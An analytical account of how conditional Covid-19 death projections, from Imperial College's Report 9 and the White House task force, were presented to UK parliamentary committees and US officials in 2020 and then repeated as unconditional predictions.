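Vallance appeared before the Health and Social Care Committee the day after Report 9 came out and the government announced its first broad restrictions. According to the transcript, *Coronavirus* (House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee, 2020, Q73), it was the chair, Jeremy Hunt, who suggested that if the previous day's announcement worked as hoped, total deaths could "potentially get below 20,000" instead of reaching the hundreds of thousands. Vallance replied that this was the hope. He called 20,000 or fewer "a good outcome", though still horrible, and mentioned for comparison that seasonal flu causes about 8,000 excess deaths a year.

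Hunt didn't say where he had found the figure of 20,000, and Vallance gave no model or probability for it. Nobody asked how wide the interval around it was. At Q76, Luke Evans, another member, asked about the uncertainty in the effects of individual measures. Vallance said the intervals were very wide, and that case isolation, for instance, might lower the peak of the epidemic by 15% to 25%.

Members could have made a rough check of the 20,000 deaths figure using the percentages Vallance gave. He expected case isolation to lower the peak by about 20%, household quarantine by 25% and general social distancing by 50%, and he warned that the effects might not simply add up. If each measure cuts what the others leave by its full percentage, the peak falls to 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50, or 30% of its uncontrolled height. Reducing Report 9's 510,000 deaths to 20,000 requires a 96% fall. Peak height and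 total deaths are different quantities, and Vallance expected shielding older people to cut deaths by a further 20% to 30%, but that is not enough to make up the difference. The 20,000 figure made sense only if the measures brought the number of people each case infects below one. Vallance described that as the aim and said the government might need to do more.

HuffPost's *20,000 UK Coronavirus Deaths Would Be 'Good' If 'Horrible' Outcome* kept close to his words and noted that at least 56 patients had died by then. The Herald reported that the measures "should keep" deaths below 20,000, presenting as an expectation what he had expressed as a hope.

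### 25 March: Ferguson's figures and their conditions

Eight days later, with the country in lockdown, Ferguson gave evidence by video while recovering from Covid-19. The session opened the public hearings of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry, *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2020), chaired by Greg Clark. Ferguson gave members a series of numbers, nearly all of which depended on a policy.

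| Question | What Ferguson said | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Q14 | Demand for intensive care peaks at about eight times capacity | The best mitigation policy, with the capacity assumed in Report 9 |
| Q14–15 | Demand peaks at about three times capacity | The same policy, with the extra beds the NHS was now planning |
| Q16 | Demand stays within capacity nationally, though some areas come under extreme stress | The measures just announced, plus the extra beds |
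| Q22 | Intensive care demand peaks in two and a half to three weeks | The measures work as expected |
| Q23 | Up to 5% of Londoners, at the outside 10%, catch the virus within about six months | The country achieves suppression |
| Q24 | Deaths are unlikely to exceed about 20,000 | "Effectively a lockdown", with intense social distancing |
| Q28 | More than 200,000 deaths | Mitigation |

Ferguson qualified his answers. At Q16 he said he was "reasonably confident", which he said was all anyone could be at that point, and at Q22 he interrupted himself to stress that "it is an if". Clark found the answer on hospital capacity "tremendously reassuring", but acknowledged that it was a prediction.

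Two members misunderstood which policy Ferguson's threefold figure described. Clark took it to describe the measures the Prime Minister had just announced, and Ferguson corrected him, saying it described mitigation, the policy the government had dropped. Later that morning, Zarah Sultana made the same mistake, telling Vallance that Ferguson had put the excess at threefold "with the new measures". Vallance answered that the government had never intended to exceed capacity, but he did not correct her.

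Ferguson's answer at Q24 had more qualifications than any other. He said deaths would "probably be unlikely to exceed about 20,000" and could be substantially lower. He attributed the figure to Report 9 and said it was "not a detailed projection based on the most current data". The team's current modelling would have to refine it. He gave no end date for the figure, although Report 9's suppression totals cover two years.

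Hunt had linked the same figure of 20,000 to a different policy. On 17 March it depended on the previous day's restrictions, which stopped short of a stay-at-home order, but on 25 March it depended on something close to a lockdown. No member pointed out that if 20,000 was a reasonable figure for the milder policy, the stricter one should have brought a lower figure, unless the epidemic had meanwhile turned out to be worse than expected.

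Ferguson gave the figure of more than 200,000 at Q28, after Aaron Bell asked whether the models took account of damage to the economy. Ferguson said it was valid to weigh that damage against the deaths under mitigation, and added that perhaps half to two thirds of the people dying of Covid-19 would have died by the end of the year anyway. This was a rough guess about how much life the victims lost, and it did not lower the projected number of Covid-19 deaths, though a listener could easily have subtracted those people from the total.

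### The news about R0

At Q36, Clark read out a question from Graham Stringer, who couldn't attend, about how sensitive the model was to its inputs. Ferguson replied that the epidemic in Europe was growing faster than early Chinese data had suggested. His team was raising its central estimate of R0 from about 2.5 to "something more of the order of 3 or a little bit above". He said this strengthened the case for strict measures, and the new value was still within the range that the groups advising SAGE had considered.

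Adam Kucharski of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine later told a Lords committee that his team had tried reproduction numbers from 1.5 to 4 in early March. But Report 9, the source of the estimate of 20,000 deaths, went no higher than 2.6. Its table therefore did not include the higher value that Ferguson now thought applied to Britain.

With all four measures in force, raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 increases projected deaths by 38% if the government acts at the earliest trigger and by 23% if it waits for the latest. The table has no row for an R0 of 3, but projected deaths would have been higher, since 3 is three times as far above 2.4 as 2.6 is.

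The trigger mattered even more. A ceiling of 20,000 deaths fits the rows in which the government acts early. With the latest trigger, which Britain had passed before it locked down, projected deaths exceed 20,000 at every value of R0. Ferguson may not have had the admissions data on 25 March, and the actual lockdown was stricter than the measures in the table. Still, the rows closest to Britain's position did not support the ceiling, even before he revised R0.

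No member asked how an R0 of 3 affected the estimate of 20,000 deaths. Clark came closest at Q37, when he asked whether the parameters were now stable and whether the reassurance about hospital capacity depended on their not changing again. Ferguson expected later revisions to be smaller and doubted that they would undermine the conclusions he had given that day. The question about deaths would have been hard to think of on the spot, because Ferguson mentioned the R0 of 3 in his last two answers, well after the one on deaths, and its significance was clear only to someone who had the table at hand. Ferguson himself had said at Q14 that he didn't have the paper in front of him.

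### What members had to read

Members had Report 9 and a set of SAGE papers released on 20 March. Vallance said (Q103) that SAGE had never before published its advice during an emergency, and that he had proposed the change. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs both Houses, also wrote notes explaining the Covid-19 models.

The SAGE papers helped members question policy. Clark quoted a paper of 9 March in which the advisers preferred a subset of measures because stringent ones might lead to a large second wave once lifted. He asked why British scientists had taken such a different view from those in Asia. Ferguson replied that the government had asked the modellers for measures that would not keep the country locked down for a year or more. Clark also noted that the papers contained little on testing and contact tracing. Ferguson said the early models left these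 out because Public Health England, the agency responsible, did not expect to have enough tests.

Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, testified the same morning that the bundle was one-sided. He saw the modellers' contribution but little from hospital doctors or public health specialists, and said it lacked three papers his journal had published in January on the severity of the disease in Wuhan. Vallance replied that he and the chief medical officer were both doctors, and that SAGE had a clinical subgroup.

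The papers differ on whether infection of about 80% of the population was a worst case or the expected result of an uncontrolled epidemic. At Q105 Vallance called 80% a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst that officials should prepare for. The figure was derived from an epidemic without constraints, and he said the country was heading for nothing close to it. Report 9 gives almost the same share, 81%, as its central result for what would happen if nobody acted to control the epidemic.

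### 2 June: the House of Lords asks about the gap

Ferguson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in June 2020 that this double meaning had affected decisions. He said that in early March the reasonable worst case was, in his view, very close to the best estimate of what would happen, but that policymakers tended to assume reality would be milder than a scenario with that name (*The science of Covid-19*, 2020, Q29). He and John Edmunds, another modeller on SAGE, were less relaxed.

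At Q31, Eliza Manningham-Buller recalled that Vallance's remark about 20,000 deaths had seemed deeply shocking at the time, and said the toll was now nearly double. Matt Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, answered that the alarming early figures described an epidemic without a lockdown. He conceded that modellers may have "dropped the ball" on hospitals and care homes. He also complained that models often have wide intervals, but only the mean gets reported. Ferguson said that hundreds if not thousands of infected people had arrived, mostly from Spain and Italy, before anyone could measure it, so the British epidemic was further ahead than his team had believed.

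Another member, Matt Ridley, cited a projection for Sweden from Uppsala University of more than 90,000 deaths by the end of May without a lockdown and 40,000 with one. Sweden had instead imposed lighter restrictions and had recorded 4,350 deaths. The difference in policy does not explain the error, since even the projection for a lockdown was nine times the toll under these looser rules. Ridley believed the Uppsala team had adapted an Imperial model, but Ferguson said they had developed their own. He accepted that Sweden's restrictions had gone "quite a long way" towards the effect of a lockdown, although its deaths were falling more slowly than elsewhere.

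### 10 June: why deaths passed 20,000

When Ferguson returned to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Clark reminded him that he had thought deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower, and asked what had gone wrong. Clark left out Ferguson's warning that the figure wasn't based on current data.

Ferguson gave two reasons. The first was the number of infections that travellers had brought in, which he now put at 1,500 to 2,000 from Italy and Spain around the first half of March. His team had estimated that border checks were missing two thirds of imported cases, but the true share was probably 90%. That would mean ten imported infections for every one found, rather than three. If an epidemic doubles every three or four days, starting with a little over three times as many infections puts it roughly a week ahead of where modellers think it is.

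The second reason was care homes, where about half the deaths had occurred. The team had assumed, in line with government policy, that care homes would be shielded, but infection rates there turned out to be perhaps four times those in the general population. Clark asked at Q878 why this had surprised Ferguson, given that he had known the policy in March. Ferguson said that nobody had carried out the policy effectively until very recently, and that his team had not foreseen how many staff worked in more than one home. Keeling said that when he asked about care homes in late March, he could not find out how many people lived in them.

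Either reason could account for most of the gap on its own. Without any care home deaths, the toll would have been about 20,000, though no policy could have prevented them all. An extra week of spread in a fast-growing epidemic could also have doubled the toll. Ferguson didn't say how much each reason had contributed, and the two overlap, because more infections in the community also meant more chances for staff to carry the virus into care homes.

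Two later answers complicate the explanation. At Q892 Ferguson said that in March his team had thought the epidemic was doubling about every 4.3 days, when at its fastest it was doubling every 3.3. Over two weeks, an epidemic grows about tenfold at the slower rate and about nineteenfold at the faster one. He had reported a higher R0 on 25 March because of this rapid growth, but nobody connected that evidence with the missed projection. At Q914 he said that the lockdown had been "a good deal more draconian" than anything in Report 9, which had assumed that most people would still go to work. He had told the Lords that contacts outside the home fell by about 85%, while his team had assumed 75%. Stricter measures should have brought deaths below the projection, so the errors that made it too low must have been larger than the gap between 20,000 and 40,000 suggests.

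Clark also asked for an updated figure. Ferguson estimated around 50,000 deaths in the first wave but gave no range because he didn't have the numbers to hand. This estimate was much closer to the count from death certificates, which reached 56,800 by August, though most of those deaths had already happened when he gave it. McKee (2021), in *“Following the science,” but was it the right science?*, compared Vallance's 20,000 with a UK toll of almost 138,000. The comparison is a fair measure of how far the country ended up from a good outcome, but the toll includes later waves, after the government had relaxed the restrictions that the hope of 20,000 depended on.

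### Locking down a week earlier

In the session's best-remembered statement (Q883), Ferguson said the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days, so locking down a week earlier "would have reduced the final death toll by at least a half". He still thought the measures were justified given what people knew at the time, and said he wouldn't second-guess them.

An epidemic that doubles every four days grows 3.4-fold in a week, and one that doubles every three days grows fivefold, so locking down a week earlier would have left between a fifth and a third as many people infected when lockdown began. A reduction of "at least a half" is therefore a cautious estimate, which is sensible because people had begun to keep apart before 23 March and growth was probably already slowing. Keeling and Nicholas Davies, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, agreed that an earlier lockdown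 would have saved lives. Keeling thought a lockdown more than a week earlier would have been very hard to put through, because advisers had told the modellers that the public would resent a long one.

Ferguson's claim is itself a conditional projection about a policy the government didn't follow. Earlier that afternoon, Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh and a member of SPI-M, had said he found the question of timing too simple because he would also need to know how strict the lockdown was, how long it lasted and what came after it. His objection applies mainly to the word "final" in Ferguson's claim. An earlier lockdown leaves more people susceptible, so the reduction in deaths lasts only if the government also prevents a later wave. Ferguson's reasoning holds up well for the first wave alone, and later studies have tried to estimate the effect more precisely.

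### Woolhouse and Giesecke

Woolhouse testified alongside Johan Giesecke, formerly Sweden's state epidemiologist. Both thought epidemiologists had had too much influence. Woolhouse objected that only one side of the decision had been modelled in full and published. He had seen nothing comparable on the harm a lockdown does to education, mental health, the economy and other medical care. He still supported the March lockdown, as a "panic measure" that he had hoped would be short. Giesecke said that politicians in both countries had, to some extent, left political decisions to the experts.

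They were also more sceptical about prediction. Woolhouse said his group explored scenarios and never made a single prediction, because nobody could foresee how people would behave or what part immunity would play. When Stringer asked whether such models were scientific, Woolhouse said they were testable. During Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, his group had predicted that cases would double within eight days, and they did. The two answers are compatible because the 2001 prediction covered only about a week, while he was declining to predict months ahead.

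Keeling took a different view in the second half of the session. "All these models are forecasts", he told members, and like weather forecasts they become less certain the further ahead they extend. Andrew Griffith asked whether giving a central estimate at all had encouraged false certainty. Davies answered that one has to anchor an estimate somewhere. Woolhouse wanted modellers to present a range of outcomes with the scenarios spelled out. The history of the 20,000 figure supports Woolhouse's view, because members remembered the one number they had heard and few of its conditions.

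Giesecke argued that most early models had severely overestimated the fatality rate, as usually happens with a new disease, because many cases, including some quite serious ones, are never diagnosed. The evidence was against him, at least for the British models. Davies said that antibody surveys of blood donors now agreed fairly well with the early estimates, and Ferguson said that his headline rates had been about right. Giesecke's point about behaviour was stronger. He said that Swedes had cut their social contacts by about 70% when the government merely asked them to. A model that assumes no voluntary change would miss this. But he acknowledged that Swedish deaths per head were similar to Britain's, and Woolhouse said that Sweden's epidemic curve was indistinguishable from Scotland's. The comparison gives little support to the view that lockdown was decisive or to the view that Sweden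 had found a much better approach.

### What the committees concluded

By early November the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had held 15 public sessions and heard more than 50 witnesses. In *The UK response to covid-19* (2021), the committee found that SAGE had at first relied particularly on epidemiological modelling, which it attributed to the scarcity of real-world data. Members regretted the early delays in publishing SAGE's evidence, minutes and membership. They shared Woolhouse's concern that the government's assessment of the decision's effects on livelihoods, schooling and mental health remained much less transparent than the epidemiology, and asked the government to publish the advice it had received on these effects. None of the committee's eight key findings deals with the accuracy of a projection or with how witnesses should present one to Parliament.

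The UK government had two months to reply to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report, according to the committee's summary, *The covid-19 pandemic* (2021). The reply, *The Government’s Response to the Science and Technology Committee report* (2021), came out in May, about four months after the report.

The committees that Clark and Hunt chaired then held a joint inquiry, which reached a harsher verdict. Their report of 12 October 2021 had the unanimous support of 22 MPs from three parties, according to *Coronavirus* (2021), an introduction to the report. Research Professional News' *Lack of adequate data and over-reliance on mathematical models* reports that the MPs concluded that Britain had followed the wrong policy on restrictions for the first three months, and that a more emphatic early policy would have led to fewer initial deaths. The same outlet's *Parliamentarians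 detail failings of scientific advice* reports that they called the early attempt to manage the spread of the virus through the population a "serious early error" that in practice meant accepting herd immunity by infection.

Criticism of over-reliance on models fits the weeks before 16 March better than the weeks after. Report 9 was also based on modelling, and it argued for the stricter policy that the MPs wished the government had adopted sooner. Ferguson said on 10 June that his team and others had modelled lockdown-type measures as early as February. By his account, new data in March showed how fast the epidemic was growing, how many of the infected would die, and that the NHS could not cope.

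## What the White House and Congress were told

In Washington, officials and the public heard the modelled death totals mainly at the White House coronavirus task force's televised briefings. Vice President Mike Pence led the task force, and Deborah Birx coordinated it. Its best-known scientist was Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Reporters asked the questions but, unlike British MPs, had no published paper to check the White House's main figure against.

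In the week of 9 March, before either group had published its totals, Congress's attending physician, Brian Monahan, told Senate staff in a private meeting that he expected 70 to 150 million Americans to catch the virus. At the 0.82% fatality ratio implied by Report 9's projected total for American deaths, that many infections would lead to between 570,000 and 1.2 million deaths.

Fauci was more guarded when he testified at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 11 and 12 March. He said he couldn't give a realistic number of cases without knowing how the country would respond, and that it could reach many millions if the country was complacent. When a member asked about Monahan's estimate, he urged caution because a model is only as good as its assumptions.

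### How Report 9 reached the White House

Ferguson said the Imperial team shared projections with the task force about a week before it published Report 9. He told CNN that the task force received the report late on Sunday 15 March and the CDC received it on Monday. He didn't know how much the paper had influenced decisions, according to the CNN story, which SouthGATV reposted as *US, UK coronavirus strategies shifted following UK epidemiologists’ ominous report*.

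That Monday, Trump announced "15 Days to Slow the Spread", guidelines that asked Americans to stay at home where they could and avoid groups of more than ten. Birx cited new information from a model and mentioned working with groups in the United Kingdom, but she didn't name the model. Political Wire's *White House Pivots After Dire Report on Death Toll* (2020) quotes a New York Times report that the guidelines "appeared to draw on" the Imperial paper.

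In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Deborah Birx* (2021), Birx said the task force had worked on the guidelines throughout the week of 10 March, using several groups' models and the experience of European countries. It chose 15 days because that was one day longer than the CDC's highest estimate for transmission. If her account is right, Report 9, which arrived on Sunday afternoon, may have strengthened the case for the guidelines but can't have been their main source. The 15-day plan was also far shorter than any policy in the report.

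Accounts differ on when Trump first heard the figure of 2.2 million deaths. Officials credited it with persuading him to stop dismissing the outbreak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Experts, Trump’s advisers doubt White House’s 240,000 coronavirus deaths estimate* (2020), a syndicated Washington Post story. But on 29 March, two weeks after the task force received Report 9, Trump said he had heard the number for the first time that day.

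### One range with several conditions

Trump made that remark in the Rose Garden while extending the guidelines to 30 April. In the White House (2020) transcript, a reporter asked about Fauci's recent statement that deaths could exceed 100,000. Fauci replied that the country could conceivably reach that number "if we do not mitigate to the extent that we're trying to do". A few minutes later Trump treated the same number as a success, saying that if deaths stayed between 100,000 and 200,000, everyone would have done "a very good job".

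Birx agreed with Trump on television the next morning. RallyPoint's *U.S. COVID-19 Death Toll Surpasses 200,000* quotes her as saying the country could have 100,000 to 200,000 deaths if people did things "almost perfectly".

She presented the range formally on 31 March. According to the White House (2020) transcript, she thanked "five or six" modellers, from Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial. She said they estimated 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths without mitigation, and 100,000 to 200,000 if every American followed the guidelines. By "mitigation" she meant any effort to slow the spread, including measures the Imperial team would have called suppression. Her slide gave the upper end of the second range as 240,000.

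A reporter then asked how many people would die if the public was only "reasonably good" at following the guidelines. Birx called the range "our real number" and said the country could do a lot better, because the range did not assume that everyone did everything they should. Later in the briefing, another reporter asked for the low end with full mitigation. Trump read out the same range, and Birx and Fauci said it assumed full mitigation.

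| Date and speaker | Deaths | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March, Fauci | 100,000 | The country slows the spread less than it is trying to | White House |
| 29 March, Trump | 100,000 to 200,000 | Everyone does "a very good job" | White House |
| 30 March, Birx | 100,000 to 200,000 | People do things "almost perfectly" | RallyPoint |
| 31 March, Birx's presentation | 100,000 to 200,000 | Every American follows the guidelines | White House |
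| 31 March, Birx's first answer | 100,000 to 200,000 | Some people don't do all they should | White House |
| 31 March, Birx and Fauci later on | 100,000 to 200,000 | Full mitigation | White House |
| 31 March, Birx on the slide's upper figure | 240,000 | Ten to 15 metropolitan areas follow New York's course | White House |

Some of these statements are compatible if "full mitigation" means that all the recommended measures are in force but some people ignore them. That reading doesn't fit "almost perfectly" or "if every American followed these". If the range was based on near-perfect behaviour, the likely death toll was above it, because real behaviour would be worse. If it was based on ordinary behaviour, people could bring the toll below 100,000 by following the measures more closely.

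A reporter asked how people could keep deaths below 100,000 if that figure already assumed full mitigation. Fauci answered that models are only as good as their assumptions and that new data might change the projection. This is true, but it addresses errors in the model rather than what people could do to reduce deaths.

Much of the first reporting included a condition with the projected death toll. The Associated Press story *Trump warns of 'rough' times ahead with new projected pandemic death toll* (Madhani, Freking and Alonso-Zaldivar, 2020) said there could be 100,000 to 240,000 deaths "even if current social distancing guidelines are maintained".

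### The University of Washington slide

Birx's next slide showed the IHME model, which she introduced as the work of a modeller at the University of Washington. She said it gave the most detail about timing and added, "But this model assumes full mitigation." She also said it was built "from cases up", although IHME worked from deaths.

IHME assumed strict distancing in every state, which did not match the policy officials described at the same briefing. The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out that Alabama and Missouri had not yet issued stay-at-home orders and that the federal guidelines ran only to the end of April. When a reporter asked about Florida, which had no statewide order either, Pence said the task force would defer to state and local health authorities.

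Birx later returned to the shaded band around IHME's curve. She correctly called it a confidence interval, but then said, "This is where we have the ability to push it down." The band showed the uncertainty in IHME's projection, but viewers could easily have thought it showed how much their behaviour could change the number of deaths. Deaths might turn out near the bottom of the band, but the model was no basis for expecting better behaviour to take them there, because it already assumed that behaviour.

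### What the White House disclosed, and who doubted it

Almost everything the public knew about the range came from a single slide. Modellers whose work the White House had used told the Washington Post that they didn't dispute the numbers but couldn't tell how officials had arrived at them. The White House refused to explain, and a representative said the task force had withheld the models out of respect for the modellers' confidentiality.

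Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University, whose models the White House had cited, said his own projections did not run far enough ahead to produce such a total. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, said the White House had contacted his centre on a Tuesday and wanted answers by Thursday. His group first replied that it couldn't work that fast, then sent numbers for "very specific scenarios" that the public never saw.

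The White House did not state a period for the range either, as PolitiFact also noted. On 31 March a reporter spoke of 100,000 deaths in "a couple of months", or 50,000 a month, and Fauci accepted this. But Report 9's total for an uncontrolled epidemic covered the whole epidemic. If the White House range covered only the first few months, deaths in later waves would add to it. Anyone checking the range against recorded deaths would not have known which end date to use.

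Some of Trump's senior advisers had doubts too. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, and the vice president's office reportedly questioned the projections' accuracy. Two anonymous officials told the Post that Fauci had said of the models at a task force meeting that week, "They don't tell you anything." The remark fits his testimony earlier that month, and Birx later said that he did not like models. In public on 31 March, however, Fauci called the model "a good model" and told Americans to prepare for 100,000 deaths. He may have thought the number was useful as a warning but given it little weight as a prediction.

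The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported that officials sometimes chose projections with "an audience of one in mind", meaning Trump. The officials said the new range had convinced him to extend the guidelines and give up his hope of reopening parts of the country by Easter, 12 April.

### What Birx told House staff in 2021

Staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis questioned Birx about the slides on 12 October 2021, more than 18 months after the briefing. She came voluntarily and was not under oath, though the law required her to answer truthfully. Her lawyer asked her not to describe conversations with Trump or his senior advisers, citing executive privilege. The subcommittee still obtained a fuller explanation of the range than the White House had given in 2020.

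Birx said the drawing on the first slide, a tall blue peak beside a low one, was a "cartoon" of what flattening a curve looks like. She believed it came from a CDC page or another public website. She had told reporters in 2020 that it was "generic", but only after one of them asked how far into the future it went.

The numbers on the slide came from 12 or 14 modellers. Her data team had brought them together for at least a day to discuss their models' assumptions and weaknesses. The groups estimated deaths through the first surge, with and without mitigation. The totals of 1.5 to 2.2 million covered deaths into the autumn or, for some models, the winter.

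For the lower range, Birx's team also used data from Italy, the only epidemic far enough along to show how fast cases and deaths could rise. Because the rise in New York City was almost identical, the team applied New York's growth to other metropolitan areas, adjusted for population, and asked how many would follow the same course. The number might be ten or 25, and Birx said the width of the range depended on it.

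By Birx's account, the range covered scenarios with different numbers of cities having outbreaks like New York's. It was not a 95% interval, and nothing she described would have given a probability that deaths would fall inside it. Her explanation is consistent with her remarks in 2020, when she called 240,000 deaths an "outside case" that she did not expect to happen.

Birx also told House staff that IHME was only one of the dozen groups, and that she had shown its graph because the other modellers had no graphics she could use. Outside experts had guessed that IHME was the main source of the lower range, partly because Birx said on 29 March that IHME had "ended up at the same numbers" as the task force. But IHME's first central estimate, 81,000, was below the bottom of the White House range, and its upper limit was 162,000.

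Birx also said in the interview that she had assembled the data to support a 30-day extension, which she already considered the minimum. Trump's talk of Easter alarmed her because she thought hospitals were about to be overrun. Other doctors on the task force suggested two 15-day periods, but she thought this would send the wrong message. The projection was therefore partly an argument for a decision the president had not yet made. It could still have been right, but someone trying to persuade a president has less reason to dwell on how the projection changes if people behave differently.

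Cutting the projected toll from between 1.5 and 2.2 million deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean preventing 87% to 95% of them. Trump used this comparison to defend the $2.2 trillion relief package that Congress had just passed, which he said "no longer sounds like a lot".

The CDC had counted about 156,000 deaths by 4 August, well inside the range projected for the first surge. This is only modest evidence for the projection, because the upper end of the range was more than twice the lower end. It is also hard to say which of the stated conditions the country had met, since behaviour that spring was neither perfect nor uniform across the states.

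### April: 60,000 as a mark of success

In April IHME's projected death toll fell to about 60,000, and Trump began to suggest that this might be the final count. According to Superville (2020) of the Associated Press, he cited it as a sign of relative success because the White House had earlier warned of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths. Recorded deaths passed 60,000 on 29 April. WHYY's *White House rejects government report projecting rising coronavirus death toll* reported more than 68,000 by 4 May.

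Trump compared projections from two different sources. The 60,000 came from IHME, and the 100,000 to 240,000 came from the task force, so part of the apparent policy success came from switching to a model that had given lower numbers from the start. IHME's first estimate was 81,000. The new figure was about a quarter lower and well within IHME's first interval.

A bigger problem was that IHME's 60,000 figure still assumed strict distancing until at least the end of May. A New York Times investigation found that Birx had told the administration in April to expect a peak followed by a slow, lasting decline like Italy's. Her optimism apparently encouraged Trump to press states in mid-April to relax their restrictions, according to HuffPost's *Dr Deborah Birx Told the White House That Coronavirus Surge Was Fading*. If the Times was right, optimistic projections that assumed continued restrictions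 contributed to the case for lifting them.

In early May, Trump raised his figure to as many as 100,000 deaths. When Fox News asked Birx about the change, she said, "Our projections have always been between 100,000 and 240,000", according to the South China Morning Post's *100,000 dead Americans*. The slide of 31 March showed the same range, but Birx had said aloud that day that it ended at 200,000. She now included 240,000 without qualification, though in March she had not expected that many deaths.

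### Three projections in the first week of May

On 4 May, the day IHME raised its projected death total to 134,475, the New York Times published an internal government projection that daily deaths would rise from about 1,750 to about 3,000 by 1 June. The document also projected that daily cases would rise from roughly 30,000 to 200,000. The White House said the document was not its own and nobody had presented it to the task force.

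Justin Lessler, the Johns Hopkins epidemiologist who built the model, said the work was unfinished and covered a wide range of possibilities. He didn't know how officials had turned it into a slide deck, according to KFF Health News' *Internal Trump Administration Model Projects Deaths Nearly Doubling as States Relax Restrictions*. The White House had a fair reason to set these numbers aside. Daily deaths fell to roughly 1,000 by early June. But the White House had not released the models behind its own range either, so outsiders couldn't compare the two.

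The next day the White House Council of Economic Advisers posted a chart with a much more hopeful curve. The Washington Post attributed it to Kevin Hassett, a former chair of the council who was then a White House adviser and had no background in infectious disease. He and a small team had built their own model when Trump wanted data to justify reopening, according to the Post report summarised in KFF Health News' *A Story of Desperation and Dysfunction*. Many White House aides took the analysis to mean that daily deaths would peak in mid-April and then drop substantially, according to a passage from the same report quoted in emptywheel's *Live and Let Die* (2020).

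The council's curve was a "cubic fit", a standard option in spreadsheet software. The software finds the formula, with terms up to the third power of time, whose curve passes closest to the recorded points. StatsChat (2020), a statistics blog, explained that extending the curve forward makes deaths fall to zero "with extreme certainty", and extending it back to December produces millions and then billions of deaths.

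An invented example shows why. Let D be daily deaths and x the number of weeks after the peak, and suppose the program fits the logarithm of deaths:

ln D = 7.6 − 0.2x² − 0.01x³

The formula gives about 47 deaths a day five weeks before the peak, 2,000 at the peak and 4 a day five weeks after it. The first two values are plausible for an epidemic like America's. But 22 weeks before the peak, it gives 32 million deaths a day, because the cubic term outweighs all the others that far from the data. The formula contains nothing about infection, immunity or distancing, so there is no more reason to trust its value for five weeks after the peak than its value for 22 weeks before.

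IHME's original curve is closely related to this one, since the logarithm of its daily deaths has the same form without the cubic term. But IHME had published the distancing assumption behind its curve, and by 5 May it no longer relied on the curve alone.

The council defended its chart on the day it appeared, saying in a post that curve fitting can make irregular data easier to read and that IHME's curves had matched the data fairly well, as quoted in Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020). Smoothing noisy daily counts is reasonable, but it doesn't require extending the line past the last recorded day, and the council's line continued to almost zero in mid-May. *What Were They Thinking* (2020), on the sociology blog Just the Social Facts, asked what the point of the cubic model could have been if nobody had meant it as a forecast.

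It is uncertain how much the curve affected policy. Business Insider (2020) repeated the Post's report that the White House was relying partly on the curve. The National Memo's *Top Trump Adviser's Model Predicts Deaths at Zero by May 15* reports that Hassett told the Post he had "never, ever said" the curve was his projection of the death count, and that his projections had not influenced any policy. Both accounts could be partly true, since aides could have read the curve as a forecast without Hassett calling it one. The curve implied almost no deaths on 15 May, but the United States recorded 1,491 that day.

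## How conditional figures came to be repeated as predictions

On 25 March 2020 Ferguson told MPs that British deaths were unlikely to exceed about 20,000 under something close to a lockdown. He was summarising what Report 9 had projected under strict measures. The same paper had projected about 500,000 deaths if nobody tried to control the epidemic. By the following evening American news sites, and Deborah Birx at the White House, had wrongly described Ferguson's figure as a cut from 500,000. Nearly everyone who repeated the claim did so in print or on camera, so one can trace how it spread and what each speaker left out.

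### From the committee to the White House

*No, British Epidemiologist Neil Ferguson Has Not 'Drastically Downgraded' His Worst-Case Projection* (Sullum, 2020) quotes Ferguson's sentence, which contained both pieces of information a listener needed. It began "We assessed in that report", which showed that the estimate was not new, and ended with the policy, "effectively a lockdown, a social distancing strategy".

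The qualifications were soon dropped. The Federalist's *The Scientist Whose Doomsday Pandemic Model Predicted Armageddon* (2020), published the next day, stated that Ferguson "now predicts" that deaths "will not exceed 20,000". The word "now" made an old result seem new, "will not" replaced "probably be unlikely to", and the sentence didn't mention the lockdown. Phil Kerpen, president of the campaign group American Commitment, tweeted the same limit, also without mentioning the lockdown. His tweet appears in *Imperial College scientist who predicted 500K coronavirus deaths in UK* (2020).

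The Daily Wire kept much more of the context but still misinterpreted the lower estimate. Lifeboat Foundation's *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Revises Model*, which appears to be a copy of the Daily Wire story, correctly gives 2.2 million American and 500,000 British deaths as the totals "if no action were taken" and mentions the British lockdown. But it then says Ferguson presented "drastically downgraded estimates" after "just one day of ordered lockdowns", treating the lockdown as the date he changed his mind rather than the reason for the lower number.

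The story also attributed the supposed change to far more people having the virus than Ferguson's team had thought. Ferguson had in fact raised his estimate of R0 to about 3 in the same session, which probably contributed to the mistake, but that revision made the outlook worse.

Several commentators used the story to question the restrictions. The Federalist's article included a tweet urging readers to be more sceptical next time "before you surrender your freedoms". Another tweet in the article mentioned the "hysterical model" alongside that day's 3.3 million jobless claims and gave its death toll as two to four million, although Report 9's American total was 2.2 million. Laura Ingraham, a Fox News host, called for a "staggered, gradual opening" of the country. TheBlaze's *Scientist behind 'gold standard' model that predicted 500K deaths in UK* went furthest, with a headline in which Ferguson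 "admits he was off".

At the White House briefing that evening, Birx told reporters that many of them would have seen "the recent report out of the UK", though Ferguson had published no new report. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks President Trump Vice President Pence Members Coronavirus Task Force Press Briefing*, she recalled the paper "that said there would be 500,000 deaths in the UK" and 2.2 million in the United States, then said, "They've adjusted that number in the UK to 20,000." She did not say which policy any of the three numbers assumed. She said the task force was looking into the adjustment in great detail.

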